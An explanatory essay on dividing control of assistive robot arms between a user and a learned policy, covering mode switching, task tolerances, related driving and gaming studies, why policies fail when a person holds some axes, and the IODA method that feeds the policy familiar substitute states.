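For many people who use assistive arms, the input device limits how many axes they can control at once. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe users whose input devices have two or three axes and whose arms have up to seven, so they have to switch between joystick modes to control every axis. For *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016) interviewed people who used such an arm every day and found that switching was a key problem because of the time and mental effort it took.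 Even able-bodied users spent about 17.4% of their working time on it.

Switching between modes becomes a bigger problem as the device gets simpler. A two-axis joystick needs three modes to cover the six components of a hand's motion, and a one-axis device needs six. CPS-VO's *Learning control sharing strategies for assistive cyber-physical systems*, a summary of a project for severely paralysed users, calls switching cumbersome with two- or three-axis joysticks and prohibitive with one-dimensional devices.

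Partitioned control could let a person with a one-axis device control a single axis for the whole task, without switching modes, while a policy moved the other five. The device determines how many axes the person controls, but not which ones, and the right axis may change partway through the task. Someone who wants to guide the height of a cup first and its tilt later would need to switch between those axes, which would reintroduce modes.

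### Which axes the task leaves free

A round cup can turn about its upright axis without affecting the water in it. Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher (2023), in *Exploiting Task Tolerances in Mimicry-based Telemanipulation*, call such an axis task-irrelevant, and an axis on which accuracy matters task-relevant. They give each axis a tolerance, which is how far the hand can be off without spoiling the task. Carrying a full cup has zero tolerance on five axes and unlimited tolerance on the sixth, the rotation about the cup's upright axis. In writing, the pen tip must be in an exact position, but the pen can tilt by up to 30° either way and spin freely. An envelope going into a mailbox can be off by up to 5 centimetres either way along the slot.

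It seems sensible to give the robot the irrelevant axes, and the same three researchers tested this with 20 people. Each participant moved a hand control that captured all six components of their motion. In one condition, the robot arm tried to copy all six. In the other, it copied only the relevant ones and used its freedom in the rest to move smoothly and avoid awkward poses. The automatic part came from an optimiser that recalculated the arm's pose 200 times a second, not from a learned policy. The division was not always strict, because where a tolerance had limits, as with the tilt of the pen, the optimiser still favoured poses closer to the person's command.

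| | Arm copies all six axes | Arm uses the slack |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: time and error combined (0 is best, 2 is worst) | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Writing: average error of the pen tip | 9.1 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Felt in control (higher is better) | 4.08 | 5.52 |
| Found the robot predictable (higher is better) | 3.88 | 5.29 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 48.3 | 33.6 |

People also did better at wiping a whiteboard, but not significantly better or worse at posting an envelope, carrying a cup or pouring. Still, 18 of the 20 preferred the arm that used the slack, and they felt *more* in control of it even though it followed fewer of their movements. The likely reason, shown in the second row of the table, is that the arm gave up accuracy nobody needed and did what people wanted on the axes they cared about. However, participants stood in the same room as the robot, and the researchers suspect that people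 watching through a delayed camera feed might find the robot's own adjustments more disturbing.

Sally's case is the awkward one because it involves two tasks with different tolerances. She controls tilt, and she expresses her whole intention through it when she waters the flowers. But the policy trained on carrying, which allows no deviation in tilt.

Suppose someone wants the picture on a cup to face a guest while the arm carries it over. She would turn the cup about its upright axis, which she can do without disrupting the carrying. So where there is a choice, a good axis for the person to control is one that matters for her purpose but not for the policy's original task. This rule is an inference from the idea of tolerances, and the experiment with 20 people doesn't test it because each task had only one purpose. Even with such an axis, the policy may still receive the cup's angle in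 its observation and react to it.

Another common reason for giving an axis to the robot is that people find it difficult to control. Wang, Sifferman and Gleicher mention systems that turn the gripper automatically for a grasp. The gripper's angle has to be right for the task, but few people care much about it as long as the object gets picked up. Difficulty is a poor guide when the person also needs the axis to express what they want. Sally may find it hard to pour evenly, but a robot that poured for her would need to know where the flowers are.

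### What people do with the axis they keep

A driver and a car can also divide control by axis. Adaptive cruise control regulates speed while the driver steers, and a lane-keeping system steers while the driver works the pedals. Neither system in the following experiment was a learned policy.

Carsten, Lai and colleagues (2012), in *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving*, put 49 people in a motion simulator with a real car cabin and had them drive the same 88-kilometre stretch of motorway three times. Everyone drove manually the first time. The second time, 25 of them had automatic speed control and 24 had automatic steering. The third time, everyone had both. The researchers told the drivers that the automation was fully reliable and also that they should take as much care as on a real road. Drivers could pass the time as they liked, with snacks, magazines, puzzles or a DVD.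 This is the average share of each drive during which a DVD was running:

| | Manual | One axis automated | Both automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed automated first | 3.5% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Steering automated first | 1.6% | 18.0% | 43.7% |

People watched hardly more than before when the car took over the speed, but far more when it took over the steering. The rise within the steering group was statistically significant, though the difference between the two groups was not (p = 0.09 in the second drive). Heart rate, which the researchers used as a sign of effort, fell by about seven beats a minute in the steering group and five in the speed group, also not a significant difference. Everyone did the drives in the same order, so some of the increase in viewing could come from growing familiarity. But the speed group was just as familiar with the road by its second drive, and its viewing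 barely rose.

Carsten and colleagues explain the pattern by what each axis demands. On a quiet motorway, a driver can hold a speed by reacting to small deviations. Steering requires her to read the road ahead. At 70 miles per hour, a car that points one degree off course drifts sideways by about half a metre every second, so a driver who steers can't look away for long. (The drift grows with speed, which makes this another pair of coupled axes.)

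If the same holds for robots, the choice of axis affects how closely a person watches everything else. Sally has to look ahead to pour along a flower bed, so she would probably notice if the arm strayed, whereas someone who only set its speed might look away. The evidence is thin, since the difference between the groups could be chance and driving on a motorway differs from controlling a robot arm. Still, an axis that is pleasant to control because it needs little attention may be a bad choice for the only person who could notice a fault.

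### Knowing which part is yours

A person also has to know which axes she controls, which is harder than it sounds. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) had ten adults who rarely or never played video games try two partly automated games. In one, a version of the cave-exploring game *Spelunky*, the computer did all the walking, climbing and jumping, and the player pressed the spacebar to use a tool. The computer chose the tool based on simple conditions, such as whether an enemy was within reach, so this too was not a learned policy like that of a trained robot controller. In the other, a fighting game based on rock, paper, scissors, the player pressed the spacebar to order a sword attack, and otherwise the computer picked one of two other weapons.

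Both games began with a tutorial that explained who controlled what, and both displayed symbols for the computer's choices, but nine of the ten players were still confused about the controls at least once. Five believed at some point that they could make the explorer jump. One wanted to steer him so badly that she pressed the left side of the spacebar to send him left and the right side to send him right. Sometimes he did go the way she wanted, which reinforced her belief that this worked. Another player felt so uninvolved that she pressed the spacebar continuously and often failed to notice when she lost.

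The study was about how people get confused. It didn't compare different ways of dividing the controls, so a designer can't use it to determine which division is clearest. But coupled axes seem likely to make this kind of mistake more common. If the arm slows down whenever Sally tilts the cup, she may conclude that tilting is how to slow it, and in a sense she would be right. *Improving the Accessibility of Digital Games Using Partial Automation* (Cimolino, 2023), from the same group, reports that such a division can let people play games they might otherwise be unable to play at all.

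A partition could also give an axis to one party and let the other step in when needed. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues, 2025), presented at that year's Cognitive Science Society conference, suggests that this has a cost, even though it sounds safer. In the experiment, as Bissett described it on the podcast Remaining Human, people pressed a key with varying force to follow something on a screen, much as a driver holds a speed with the pedal. They had to stop when the screen turned red. In some parts of the experiment, they knew that an AI would usually, but not always, stop for them.

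People stopped significantly more slowly when they shared the job with the AI, even when it did not step in. *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, a preprint on this work, reports 40 participants and calls the AI an automated system. Nothing in Bissett's account suggests it was a trained policy. He stresses that people had no phone to look at and kept responding throughout, so distraction is not an obvious explanation.

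Here the person and the machine could both stop the same action, so control was not divided by axis. The result is closer to an argument for dividing it that way. If only Sally can correct the wrist, she has no one to wait for when the cup tips too far. The result applies more directly to an emergency stop. If the arm usually halts by itself before it hits something, Sally may be slow to press the button when it doesn't. Bissett warns against concluding that such automation should be removed, since a machine that does step in often stops much faster than a person would.

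## Why does a competent policy misbehave when a person holds some axes?

Suppose Sally tilts the wrist and the arm slows to a crawl, although she left its speed to the policy. This could happen for four reasons. Training may never have covered a cup at that angle, so the policy's output there is more or less arbitrary. Training may have covered that angle as a failure, where slowing down earned the most reward. The policy may have chosen a speed that made sense only with the wrist motion that Sally replaced. Or the policy's inputs may contradict each other, because one of them describes a wrist command that the robot never carried out.

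Sally sees the same slow arm in every case, but a designer who wants to fix it has to know which one it is.

### How a person changes the states a robot visits

If the policy runs by itself many times, the states it passes through form a distribution, which gives the share of time the robot spends in each:

$$d_\pi(s)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps in a run and $P(s_t=s\mid\pi)$ is the probability that the robot is in state $s$ at step $t$. Runs in which a person controls some of the axes give a second distribution, $d_{\pi,u}$. The difference between the two distributions is a *distribution shift* caused by the user. Both distributions differ from the training data, which also includes the policy's clumsy attempts from early in training.

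The feedback that normally keeps a robot in familiar states stops working on the axes that the person holds. Sally's cup tilts about three degrees more at every step because the robot discards the policy's corrections. If the robot instead added them to her command of 0.5 radians per second, and each correction was four times the tilt, the tilt would stop growing at 0.125 radians, or about 7 degrees, where the correction would cancel her command. Under partitioned control, the cup passes that angle on the third step.

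The same thing can be put in terms of chance. Say that at each step there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the person's input takes the robot out of the familiar states. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and the policy always gets back within a step, a run of 100 steps contains about one unfamiliar step. If it never gets back, the expected number is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

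which comes to about 37 steps out of 100. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the total grows roughly with the square of the run's length. At 0.1% per step, for example, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number from about 5 to about 19. Real robots fall somewhere between these extremes.

The RoboRecover benchmark gives some idea of how much accumulated errors matter, although no person holds an axis in it. When Li and colleagues started their best policy 30 steps earlier than usual, when less had gone wrong, its success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0%.

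### States that training never covered

A neural network produces an output for any input, but training directly shapes its outputs only for the states it encounters. In other states, the output is a by-product of that training, though it may happen to be sensible. The typical symptom is motion that serves no evident purpose, not even the one the policy was trained for, and that changes a lot when the state changes a little. To test whether unfamiliar states are the cause, a designer can measure how far the robot's state is from the nearest training states and check whether failures become more common with distance.

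The broadest evidence that good policies fail in this way comes from relay tests by Lan and colleagues, in which one policy takes over a simulated robot in the middle of another's run. They trained ten policies with each of four algorithms on each of four robots, for a total of 160. They ran each policy 200 times, kept the best 100 runs, and drew five states from each. They then tested whether another policy could continue from one of those states for 500 steps without falling.

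| Share of tests that ended in a fall | Humanoid | Two-legged walker | One-legged hopper | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC policy, continuing its own runs | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| SAC policy, continuing another SAC policy's runs | 38.0% | 26.9% | 32.6% | 2.7% |
| PPO policy, continuing another PPO policy's runs | 81.6% | 70.1% | 56.5% | 3.5% |
| SAC policy trained from more varied starts, continuing another SAC policy's runs | 5.8% | 7.3% | 9.8% | – |

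Individual policies varied widely around these averages. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points, so some coped well and others hardly at all.

When Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid policies, they found almost no overlap, even between policies trained with the same algorithm. Each policy held the robot's upper body in its own posture and balanced around it. A policy that takes over from another therefore has to move the body into its own posture without falling. In partitioned control, a person who controls the robot's arms also imposes a posture, but the policy cannot move the arms back to its own.

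The last row of the table is the best evidence that unfamiliar states cause the falls. In that row, each policy began some training runs from states it had reached earlier in training, favouring those it currently rated worst. The algorithm and the three million training steps stayed the same. The starting states do have to be varied, however. In a simpler version of the method, starts borrowed from a single other policy raised the failure rate on the humanoid to 55.7%, while starts from eight policies lowered it to 11.4%. Training with disturbed sensor readings was a poor substitute, since policies trained that way still failed 77.0% of handovers among themselves.

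SAC also learns an estimate of future reward, which takes little computation to monitor but is an unreliable warning of failure. On the humanoid, the estimate averaged 590 in a policy's own states, 305 in other policies' states from which the policy carried on successfully, and 103 in those from which it fell. But individual values varied widely, and on the hopper the averages for success and failure were almost the same (355 and 337). A policy should also produce a low estimate for a state that it met many times in training and that always went badly, so a low estimate doesn't show that a state is unfamiliar.

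The newest tests of this kind, from November 2026, use simulated robot arms and policies that learned by imitating demonstrations. In one of them, reported in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent built on a language model moves the gripper close to an object and then hands over to a policy that grasps it. The policy succeeded in at least 82.2% of trials from new starting poses within 40 millimetres of the training paths, but in only 59.1% from those beyond 60 millimetres. A gradual decline like this is what one would expect if distance from the training data is the problem.

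In an older system, an agent calls a policy trained on whole tasks. When the agent corrected the arm and called the policy a second time, the gripper was on average 80.1 millimetres from the training paths, and only 36.8% of those episodes succeeded. Distance probably does not fully explain the low success rate, because the agent makes a second call only when the first has failed, so those episodes were likely harder from the start.

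In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more ordinary practice would close the gap. They recorded a policy's failures in a simulator, had a single person take over from some of them, and trained the policy further on that person's recoveries. They then restored other failures exactly and started the policy from there. The retrained policy's recovery rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than that of a policy given the same number of updates on ordinary demonstrations, so the policy had lacked practice in the right states. But its success rate from normal starting positions fell by 30.0 points, which shows that a policy can become less reliable in old states as it becomes more reliable in new ones.

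A policy can also struggle in states it reached by itself. On one of RoboRecover's two simulation platforms, policies restarted in the middle of their own failed runs recovered only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best of the other policies recovered 58% to 70% of the time from the same states. Selection explains much of this gap, because the benchmark drew those states from runs in which the restarted policy had failed.

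### The humanoid with the raised arm

All of these tests pass the whole robot from one controller to another. A simulated humanoid in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) comes closer to partitioned control, because its policy had to keep balancing while something else held the arms.

The robot is 1.91 metres tall and weighs 69 kilograms. Its policy commands 11 joints in the legs and waist, and separate motor drives hold the 10 joints of the arms and neck. In an early version, the arms stayed in one position throughout training. When one arm was then held out to the side, the robot fell. Its tilt grew from 0.24 to 0.97 over two seconds. Bora gives no unit, but if these are radians, the robot's lean grew from about 14 degrees to about 56.

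An arm held out sideways pulls the body towards that side for as long as it stays there. The hip joint that swings the leg sideways has to resist this pull, and it already carries the heaviest load in walking. Training in this project included random pushes, and walking robots fell in only 3% of tests with pushes of the size used in training. But those pushes were brief, and the policy had never had to lean against a constant load.

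It is also possible that no policy could have kept this robot upright with its arm out. Bora's later policies, which trained with moving arms, stayed upright through fast arm motions. That is evidence against this explanation, though the test was different. The size of the effect is harder to judge, partly because Bora derived the robot's masses by treating its parts as solid material, which may make the arms heavier than real ones. The work has one author and one training seed, it took place entirely in simulation, and Bora doesn't say how many times the fall occurred. It can't be used to estimate how often such falls would happen, though it shows how one can.

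Some designers assume the problem is negligible. *SEEC* (2025), a method for steadying a humanoid's hands while it walks, assumes that the arms are light enough, relative to the lower body, to exert hardly any force on the base, and that the walking policy can handle whatever disturbance remains. Both assumptions may hold for a robot with light arms that moves them briefly. At least the second failed on Bora's robot, and the first could fail if the operator picks up a heavy object, even with a light arm.

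### States that training treated as failures

In the 2023 version of Sally's story, the arm halts over one flower because of a response it learned from spills in training. Such a response usually involves several axes, but under partitioned control the robot carries out the policy's commands on only some of them. Suppose the cup is tilted by 0.1 radians and the policy proposes (0, 0, 0, −0.2), which means "stop moving and level the cup". If the policy controls every axis, this takes half a second and the arm moves on. But if Sally controls the wrist, the robot stops and discards the levelling command. The cup is still tilted at the next step, so the policy proposes the same action again, and the arm stays stopped for as long as she pours. Someone who had watched every training run, including the spills, might still not expect this.

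When this is the cause, the arm does the same thing each time, and its behaviour makes sense for the original task. A designer can test for this by recreating the state in a simulator and giving the wrist back to the policy. If the policy levels the cup and completes the delivery, training has covered this situation. If the arm thrashes about, training probably hasn't covered it. The designer can also search the stored training data for similar states, or retrain the policy without the spilling penalty and see whether the arm still stops.

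Sheidlower and colleagues built one policy of each kind for a simple navigation simulation. One moved erratically outside its workspace, and the other had learned not to advance there. In their later study with a real arm, they also penalised spilling, so the base policy's erratic motion may have had both causes.

A single motion can begin in states the policy encountered in training and continue into states it never encountered. The simulators in the relay tests end a run as soon as the robot falls, so a policy gets plenty of practice at nearly falling but none at lying on the floor. Similarly, if a cup policy's training runs ended at the first spill, it would have trained only on tilts up to that point.

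A learned stop is also not obviously a fault. If Sally had accidentally bumped the control while the gripper held a cup of hot tea, she would want the arm to stop. The policy cannot distinguish the two cases, because the tilt is the same and its observation doesn't include what she is trying to do. If a designer trains the policy not to stop so that it helps with the flowers, it also won't stop when she bumps the control while moving the tea.

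### Axes trained to work together

A policy can fail even when the state is familiar. For example, a task might have only one state and actions with two components, each either L or R. The reward is 1 if the components match and 0 otherwise.

| | Second component L | Second component R |
|---|---|---|
| First component L | 1 | 0 |
| First component R | 0 | 1 |

During training, the policy chooses both components. (L, L) and (R, R) are equally good, and this policy happens to settle on (L, L). It earns 1 every time, the best possible score. Then a person takes over the first component and plays R. The policy still outputs (L, L), the robot carries out (R, L), and the score is 0.

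There is nothing unfamiliar about the state, since it's the only one there is. Nor is there anything wrong with the policy's L as a partner for its own L. It learned

$$a_2=\arg\max_{a} r(\mathrm{L},a)=\mathrm{L}$$

whereas the person needs the answer to a different problem, $\arg\max_a r(\mathrm{R},a)=\mathrm{R}$. Repeating the task doesn't help, because the policy receives no information about the person's choice and so plays L forever. A policy that picked (L, L) half the time and (R, R) half the time would also score 1 alone, but it would average only 0.5 with a person who always plays R. The person could of course switch to L, if she knew about the convention and had no reason of her own for playing R.

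A robot carrying a cup might need to match the cup's tilt to the arm's acceleration. When the arm accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the surface of the water tilts by about 11.5 degrees, and a policy that has learned to move fast without spilling might tip the cup by the same amount. Suppose a person takes over the wrist and holds the cup upright, thinking this is safest. If the policy still accelerates the arm at that rate, a full cup will spill, even though an upright cup and a quick start are each harmless on their own.

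Research on teams of agents studies this problem as *zero-shot coordination*, which means working with a partner without having practiced together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that swerve to avoid each other. Robots that train together settle on left or on right, and either works. When robots from separate training runs meet, they crash half the time. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) recounts the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, where policies that score well together fail with partners that trained separately.

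The standard test in that field is *cross-play*, which *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) describes as an easy substitute for tests with people. Researchers train several teams separately, swap their members and compare the scores. A similar test should work for the axes of a single robot. A designer would train the policy several times, then let one copy command the wrist while another commands everything else. If every copy does well alone but the mixtures fail immediately from ordinary starting states, the axes depend on each other. A quicker test is to restore a familiar state in a simulator, keep the person's command fixed, and try other values on the remaining axes. If some of them do much better than the policy's proposed values, the problem is the combination of those values with the person's command.

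Neither of these adaptations appears in the work on teams, which pairs complete agents and doesn't divide a robot's axes. We therefore don't know whether mismatched axes cause many failures in real partitioned control. They probably cause some, because a robot policy computes all its axes together and isn't trained to make one work without the others.

An action can also depend on the actions meant to follow it. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) deals with a policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite positioning is unreliable. A safety filter that looked one step ahead and overrode the policy's actions disrupted its learned strategies for resolving conflicts. Changing the policy's observations instead of its actions worked better, though the filter has the advantage that its guarantee holds whatever the policy does.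 The filter replaced the drone's whole action, so the result is only indirect evidence about a person who holds a single axis.

### Inputs that contradict each other

Many policies, including Bora's humanoid policy, receive their own previous action as part of the observation. As long as the policy commands every axis and nothing alters its output, that action is the one the robot executed. Once a person takes an axis, the action the policy proposed and the action the robot executed differ, and the software has to put one of them in the observation.

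The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same mismatch in systems where a safety layer clips or corrects a policy's output. It recommends recording the executed action and the fact that something intervened. That advice concerns training logs, and it is less clear that it solves the problem for a policy's inputs.

In Sally's second step, the policy proposed (0.10, 0, 0, −0.2) and the robot executed (0.10, 0, 0, 0.5). If the software feeds back the proposed action, the policy's inputs indicate that the wrist was commanded to level the cup but tilted it further. In training, that could happen only if something had pushed the wrist, so the policy may react as if to a push or an unexpected load. If the software feeds back the executed action, the command and the motion agree, but the policy has probably not commanded a roll of 0.5 while carrying a cup since early in training,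 if ever, so the input is unfamiliar.

A record of Sally's past commands also gives the policy information only about the past. It can show that she has taken the wrist, but it can't contain the turn she is about to make. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) makes the same point about a humanoid whose commands pass through a safety filter. Suppose the robot's hand is approaching a sphere that sits just to the left or just to the right of its path. The filter hasn't corrected anything yet, so the policy gets the same inputs in both cases and produces the same output, although it should dodge in opposite directions.

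If the previous-action input is causing the misbehaviour, the policy's behaviour changes almost as soon as the person takes over, before the robot has moved far, and changes again if a programmer alters what goes into that input. A designer can test for this by holding the sensor readings from one moment fixed and comparing the policy's outputs for different previous actions. A policy that receives no past actions and keeps no memory can't have this problem.

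It also can't explain most of the failures described above. In RoboRecover, every policy starts with a fresh history when it takes over. Bora's policy never commanded the arms, and nothing replaced its commands to the legs, so its previous action was accurate until the fall.

### Several causes in one pour

More than one of these causes can operate in a single run, and the order in which they appear can help to separate them. Suppose the arm runs at ten steps a second and Sally starts to turn the wrist while the cup is level. At the first step, the state is familiar and the previous action is one the robot carried out. If the arm responds badly to that step, the likely cause is the combination of her command with the policy's. From the second step on, the previous-action input can also be wrong. Over the next few steps the cup tilts by several degrees. A carrying policy will often have met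 and corrected a tilt of that size, so it may now attempt a learned recovery. After a second the tilt is close to 29 degrees, which may be larger than any tilt in training.

The boundaries depend on the policy's training history. A policy that spilled often during training might have had plenty of experience with a 29-degree tilt. To use the timing, the robot has to log the state, the proposed action, the executed action and the policy's complete input at every step, because a video would show only that the arm slowed down. Fixing one problem can also expose another. If a designer trains the arm not to stop when it spills, it will keep moving while Sally tilts the cup to angles the policy has never encountered.

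## Can the robot be made to act as the user expects without retraining?

Sally has only an afternoon for her flowers, which isn't long enough to train a new policy. IODA (Imaginary Out-of-Distribution Actions) changes the policy's input instead of the policy itself. When the robot's state differs from every state Sally has watched, IODA gives the policy a similar one that she has watched, and the policy acts as if the robot were in that state. For example, while the real cup is pouring, the policy receives a state in which the cup is level, so it keeps moving the robot along the flower bed.

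### What the user expects

Sally's expectation, $W(s)$, depends on $D$, the rollouts she has watched, and on her own command, since she knows that she is turning the wrist. For Sheidlower and colleagues, a watched state $s'$ is a better input for the policy than the real state $s$ if

$$d\big(W(s),\,T(s,u\circ\pi^*(s))\big)\;\ge\;d\big(W(s),\,T(s,u\circ\pi^*(s'))\big)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two states. The left side is Sally's surprise if the policy acts on the real state, and the right side is her surprise if it acts on the substitute. (Strictly, the inequality also holds when the two are equal.) On both sides the robot starts from $s$, its real state, and Sally's command is the same. Only the policy's input differs.

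Suppose the cup is halfway along the bed, at 0.50 metres, and tilted by 29 degrees. Sally expects it to be at 0.51 metres and 32 degrees one step later. If the policy receives the real state, it stops the arm, so the cup ends up at 0.50 metres and 32 degrees, one centimetre short of where she expected it. If the policy instead receives a state in which the cup is level, it moves the arm at its usual speed, and the cup ends up at the position and tilt she expected.

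The robot can't check the inequality without the true $W$, so IODA assumes that people expect what they saw in the most similar watched state. If that is exactly right, $W(s)$ is the outcome of acting on the nearest watched state, so the right side is zero and no other input can do better. The case for the method therefore depends on this assumption and on a distance that ranks similarity as people do. The assumption could be wrong for some people. For example, someone who has only seen clean deliveries might still guess that a cup-carrying robot stops when it spills.

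A similar idea appeared earlier in planning research. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) has a robot look for a plan that is both efficient and close to what a person would expect. IODA has no term for efficiency, so it never weighs predictability against doing the original task well.

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) drops the assumption that the person's expectations stay fixed while they watch. Sally's expectations will change too, since after one pour she will know what the arm does with a tilted cup. Adding that run to $D$ to reflect what she has learned would backfire, because the tilted states would then count as familiar, IODA would stop replacing them, and the arm would go back to stopping over one flower.

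### New to the user or new to the policy

Whether Sally has watched a state and whether the policy has trained on it are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

| | Familiar to the policy | Unfamiliar to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to Sally** | A level cup on its usual path | A heavy mug that makes the arm sag more than it ever did in training, but that she has often watched it carry |
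| **Unfamiliar to Sally** | A spill, which happened many times in training | A cup tilted further than it ever was in training |

IODA checks only whether Sally knows the state. If she does (top row), it leaves the policy's input unchanged, and if she doesn't (bottom row), it replaces the input with a state she has watched. The policy may carry the heavy mug badly, but Sally has seen it do so before and can plan around it. In the bottom row, the same substitution handles both a learned stop and erratic motion, because the watched states come from successful runs, in which the policy generally works well.

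Most detectors for robots measure what is unusual for the policy rather than for the user. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), for example, measures novelty in the internal representation that the policy computes from its observations. A small network learns to match the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations, and the two disagree on new ones. Such a detector should flag the cup that is tilted too far. It could easily miss the ordinary spill that surprises Sally in the 2023 story, because the policy has trained on plenty of spills.

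### How IODA works

Before anyone uses the robot, its designer records rollouts of the policy running alone and trains a detector on the states in them. After that, IODA repeats the following steps:

1. The detector checks the robot's real state $s$.
2. If $s$ is familiar, the policy computes its action from $s$.
3. If it is not, the program searches the watched rollouts for the state $s'$ nearest to $s$, and the policy computes its action from $s'$.
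4. The user's command replaces the policy's output on the user's axes.
5. The robot carries out the combined action from its real state, and the loop starts again.

For an unfamiliar state, this amounts to

$$s'=\arg\min_{x\in D} d(s,x),\qquad a=Su+(I-S)\,\pi^*(s'),\qquad s_{t+1}=T(s,a)$$

For $d$, Sheidlower and colleagues use the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the two states, component by component.

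In the earlier example, the cup is at 29 degrees and Sally commands a roll of 0.5. From the real state, the policy proposes (0, 0, 0, −0.2), which means "stop and level the cup". IODA finds a watched state with a nearly level cup at the same point of the bed, from which the policy proposes (0.10, 0, 0, 0). Sally's roll replaces the last value, so the robot executes (0.10, 0, 0, 0.5). The arm moves on by a centimetre while the cup tips a little further.

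The steps above follow the 2023 paper, which keeps $s$ and $s'$ separate. The pseudocode in the 2024 paper writes the watched state into $s$ and then computes the robot's next state from that same $s$. Followed literally, it would make the cup jump from 29 degrees to level, and one step later the cup would be at about 3 degrees. This error is harmless on a real robot, because the next state comes from the sensors. In a simulator, however, the same lines would return the cup to upright whenever it tilted too far, which would make the results misleadingly good.

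IODA doesn't need the policy's training data, its reward or access to its network. Anyone who can run the policy can record the rollouts IODA uses. However, the method doesn't address axes that training has coupled, since Sally's command still replaces the policy's wrist motion.

### Recognising an unfamiliar state

Both Tufts papers use Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) as their detector. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues designed it in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018) for cases with plenty of normal examples and hardly any abnormal ones. That fits Sally's case, since the watched rollouts contain no pouring.

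A neural network $\phi$ turns each state $x$ into a point in another space. Training pulls the points for all $n$ watched states towards a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\text{a penalty on large weights}$$

To pack the points tightly, the network has to learn what the watched states have in common, such as a level cup. A state without that feature should land further from the centre. After training, a state's novelty score is its squared distance from the centre, and the detector flags the state as unfamiliar if the score exceeds a threshold. But training does not force states with a tilted cup outwards, because the training data contains none.

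The network can trivially score perfectly in this training by sending every state to the centre. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse, and a collapsed detector would flag no state as unfamiliar. They prove that it can happen if the centre is adjusted during training or if the network's layers contain bias terms (constants added to a layer's output). They therefore leave out the bias terms and fix the centre beforehand at the average of the untrained network's outputs.

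A variant of the method also learns the sphere's radius, with a setting $\nu$ that limits the share of training examples outside the sphere. At $\nu$ = 0.05, for instance, up to about 5% of the states Sally has watched would count as unfamiliar. This has very little effect on IODA, because the nearest watched state to each of these is the state itself, so the policy receives the same input as before.

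Missed detections do more damage, because the policy then acts on a state that Sally doesn't know. Two later papers give reasons to expect them. According to *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023), the sphere can contain large empty regions, and a tilted cup that lands in one would pass as familiar. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that the centre and radius are set by rules of thumb, that collapse remains a risk, and that the detector gives no reasons for its decisions. If the arm stops when Sally turns the wrist, a designer can't easily find out from the detector why it failed to react. Both papers propose rival methods, so the flaws help their case. Neither paper tested the detector on a robot's states, nor did Ruff and colleagues, who used images.

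### A test in simulation

The 2023 paper tested IODA on a point that moves on a plane. The policy had learned to reach any goal inside a rectangular workspace, and its reward at each step was minus the distance to the goal. A simulated user then took over motion along x while the policy kept control of y. The user aimed to steer the point to intermediate goals outside the workspace and then to the main goal.

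Sheidlower and colleagues trained two base policies with SAC. They penalized both for leaving the workspace. They also penalized the second for moving along y while outside, which taught it to come back before doing anything else. They recorded 1,000 rollouts, trained Deep SVDD detectors on their states, and used the L1 distance to find substitutes. A program simulated the user by moving optimally along x towards the next intermediate goal.

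| | Result |
|---|---|
| Policy penalised for leaving, without IODA | Moved erratically outside the workspace and reached both goals only half the time |
| Policy also penalised for moving along y outside, without IODA | Would not advance along y outside, which kept the user from the intermediate goals |
| IODA | Reached every intermediate goal, then the main goal |

Suppose the workspace ends at x = 1 and the user has steered the point to x = 1.5. The nearest watched state is at about x = 1 and the same y. From there the policy moves along y towards the main goal. The substitution works here because the user needs that same movement to pass the intermediate goal.

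The result is only a proof of concept. The paper reports IODA's result once, without specifying which of the two policies was used or how many trials were run. The simulated user has no expectations, so the test can't show whether people's expectations match those assumed in $W$. A person also wouldn't sit through 1,000 rollouts. Distance is easy to measure in the plane because x and y have the same units, and Sheidlower and colleagues themselves point out that distances in this task are fairly well defined. Their later study used the same method on a real arm with human operators.

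### Which watched state is nearest?

On a robot arm, a state mixes metres with angles, and the L1 distance adds them together. Suppose a state consists of just two numbers, the cup's position along the flower bed and its tilt. The real cup is at 0.50 metres with a tilt of 60 degrees, and Sally has watched two states:

| | Position | Tilt | Distance with tilt in radians | Distance with tilt in degrees |
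|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 m | 5° | 0 + 0.96 = 0.96 | 0 + 55 = 55 |
| B | 0.10 m | 12° | 0.40 + 0.84 = 1.24 | 0.40 + 48 = 48.4 |

A is nearer when the file uses radians. Switching the file to degrees makes B nearer, and the policy then receives a position 40 centimetres behind the real one, even though nothing about the robot, the flowers or Sally has changed.

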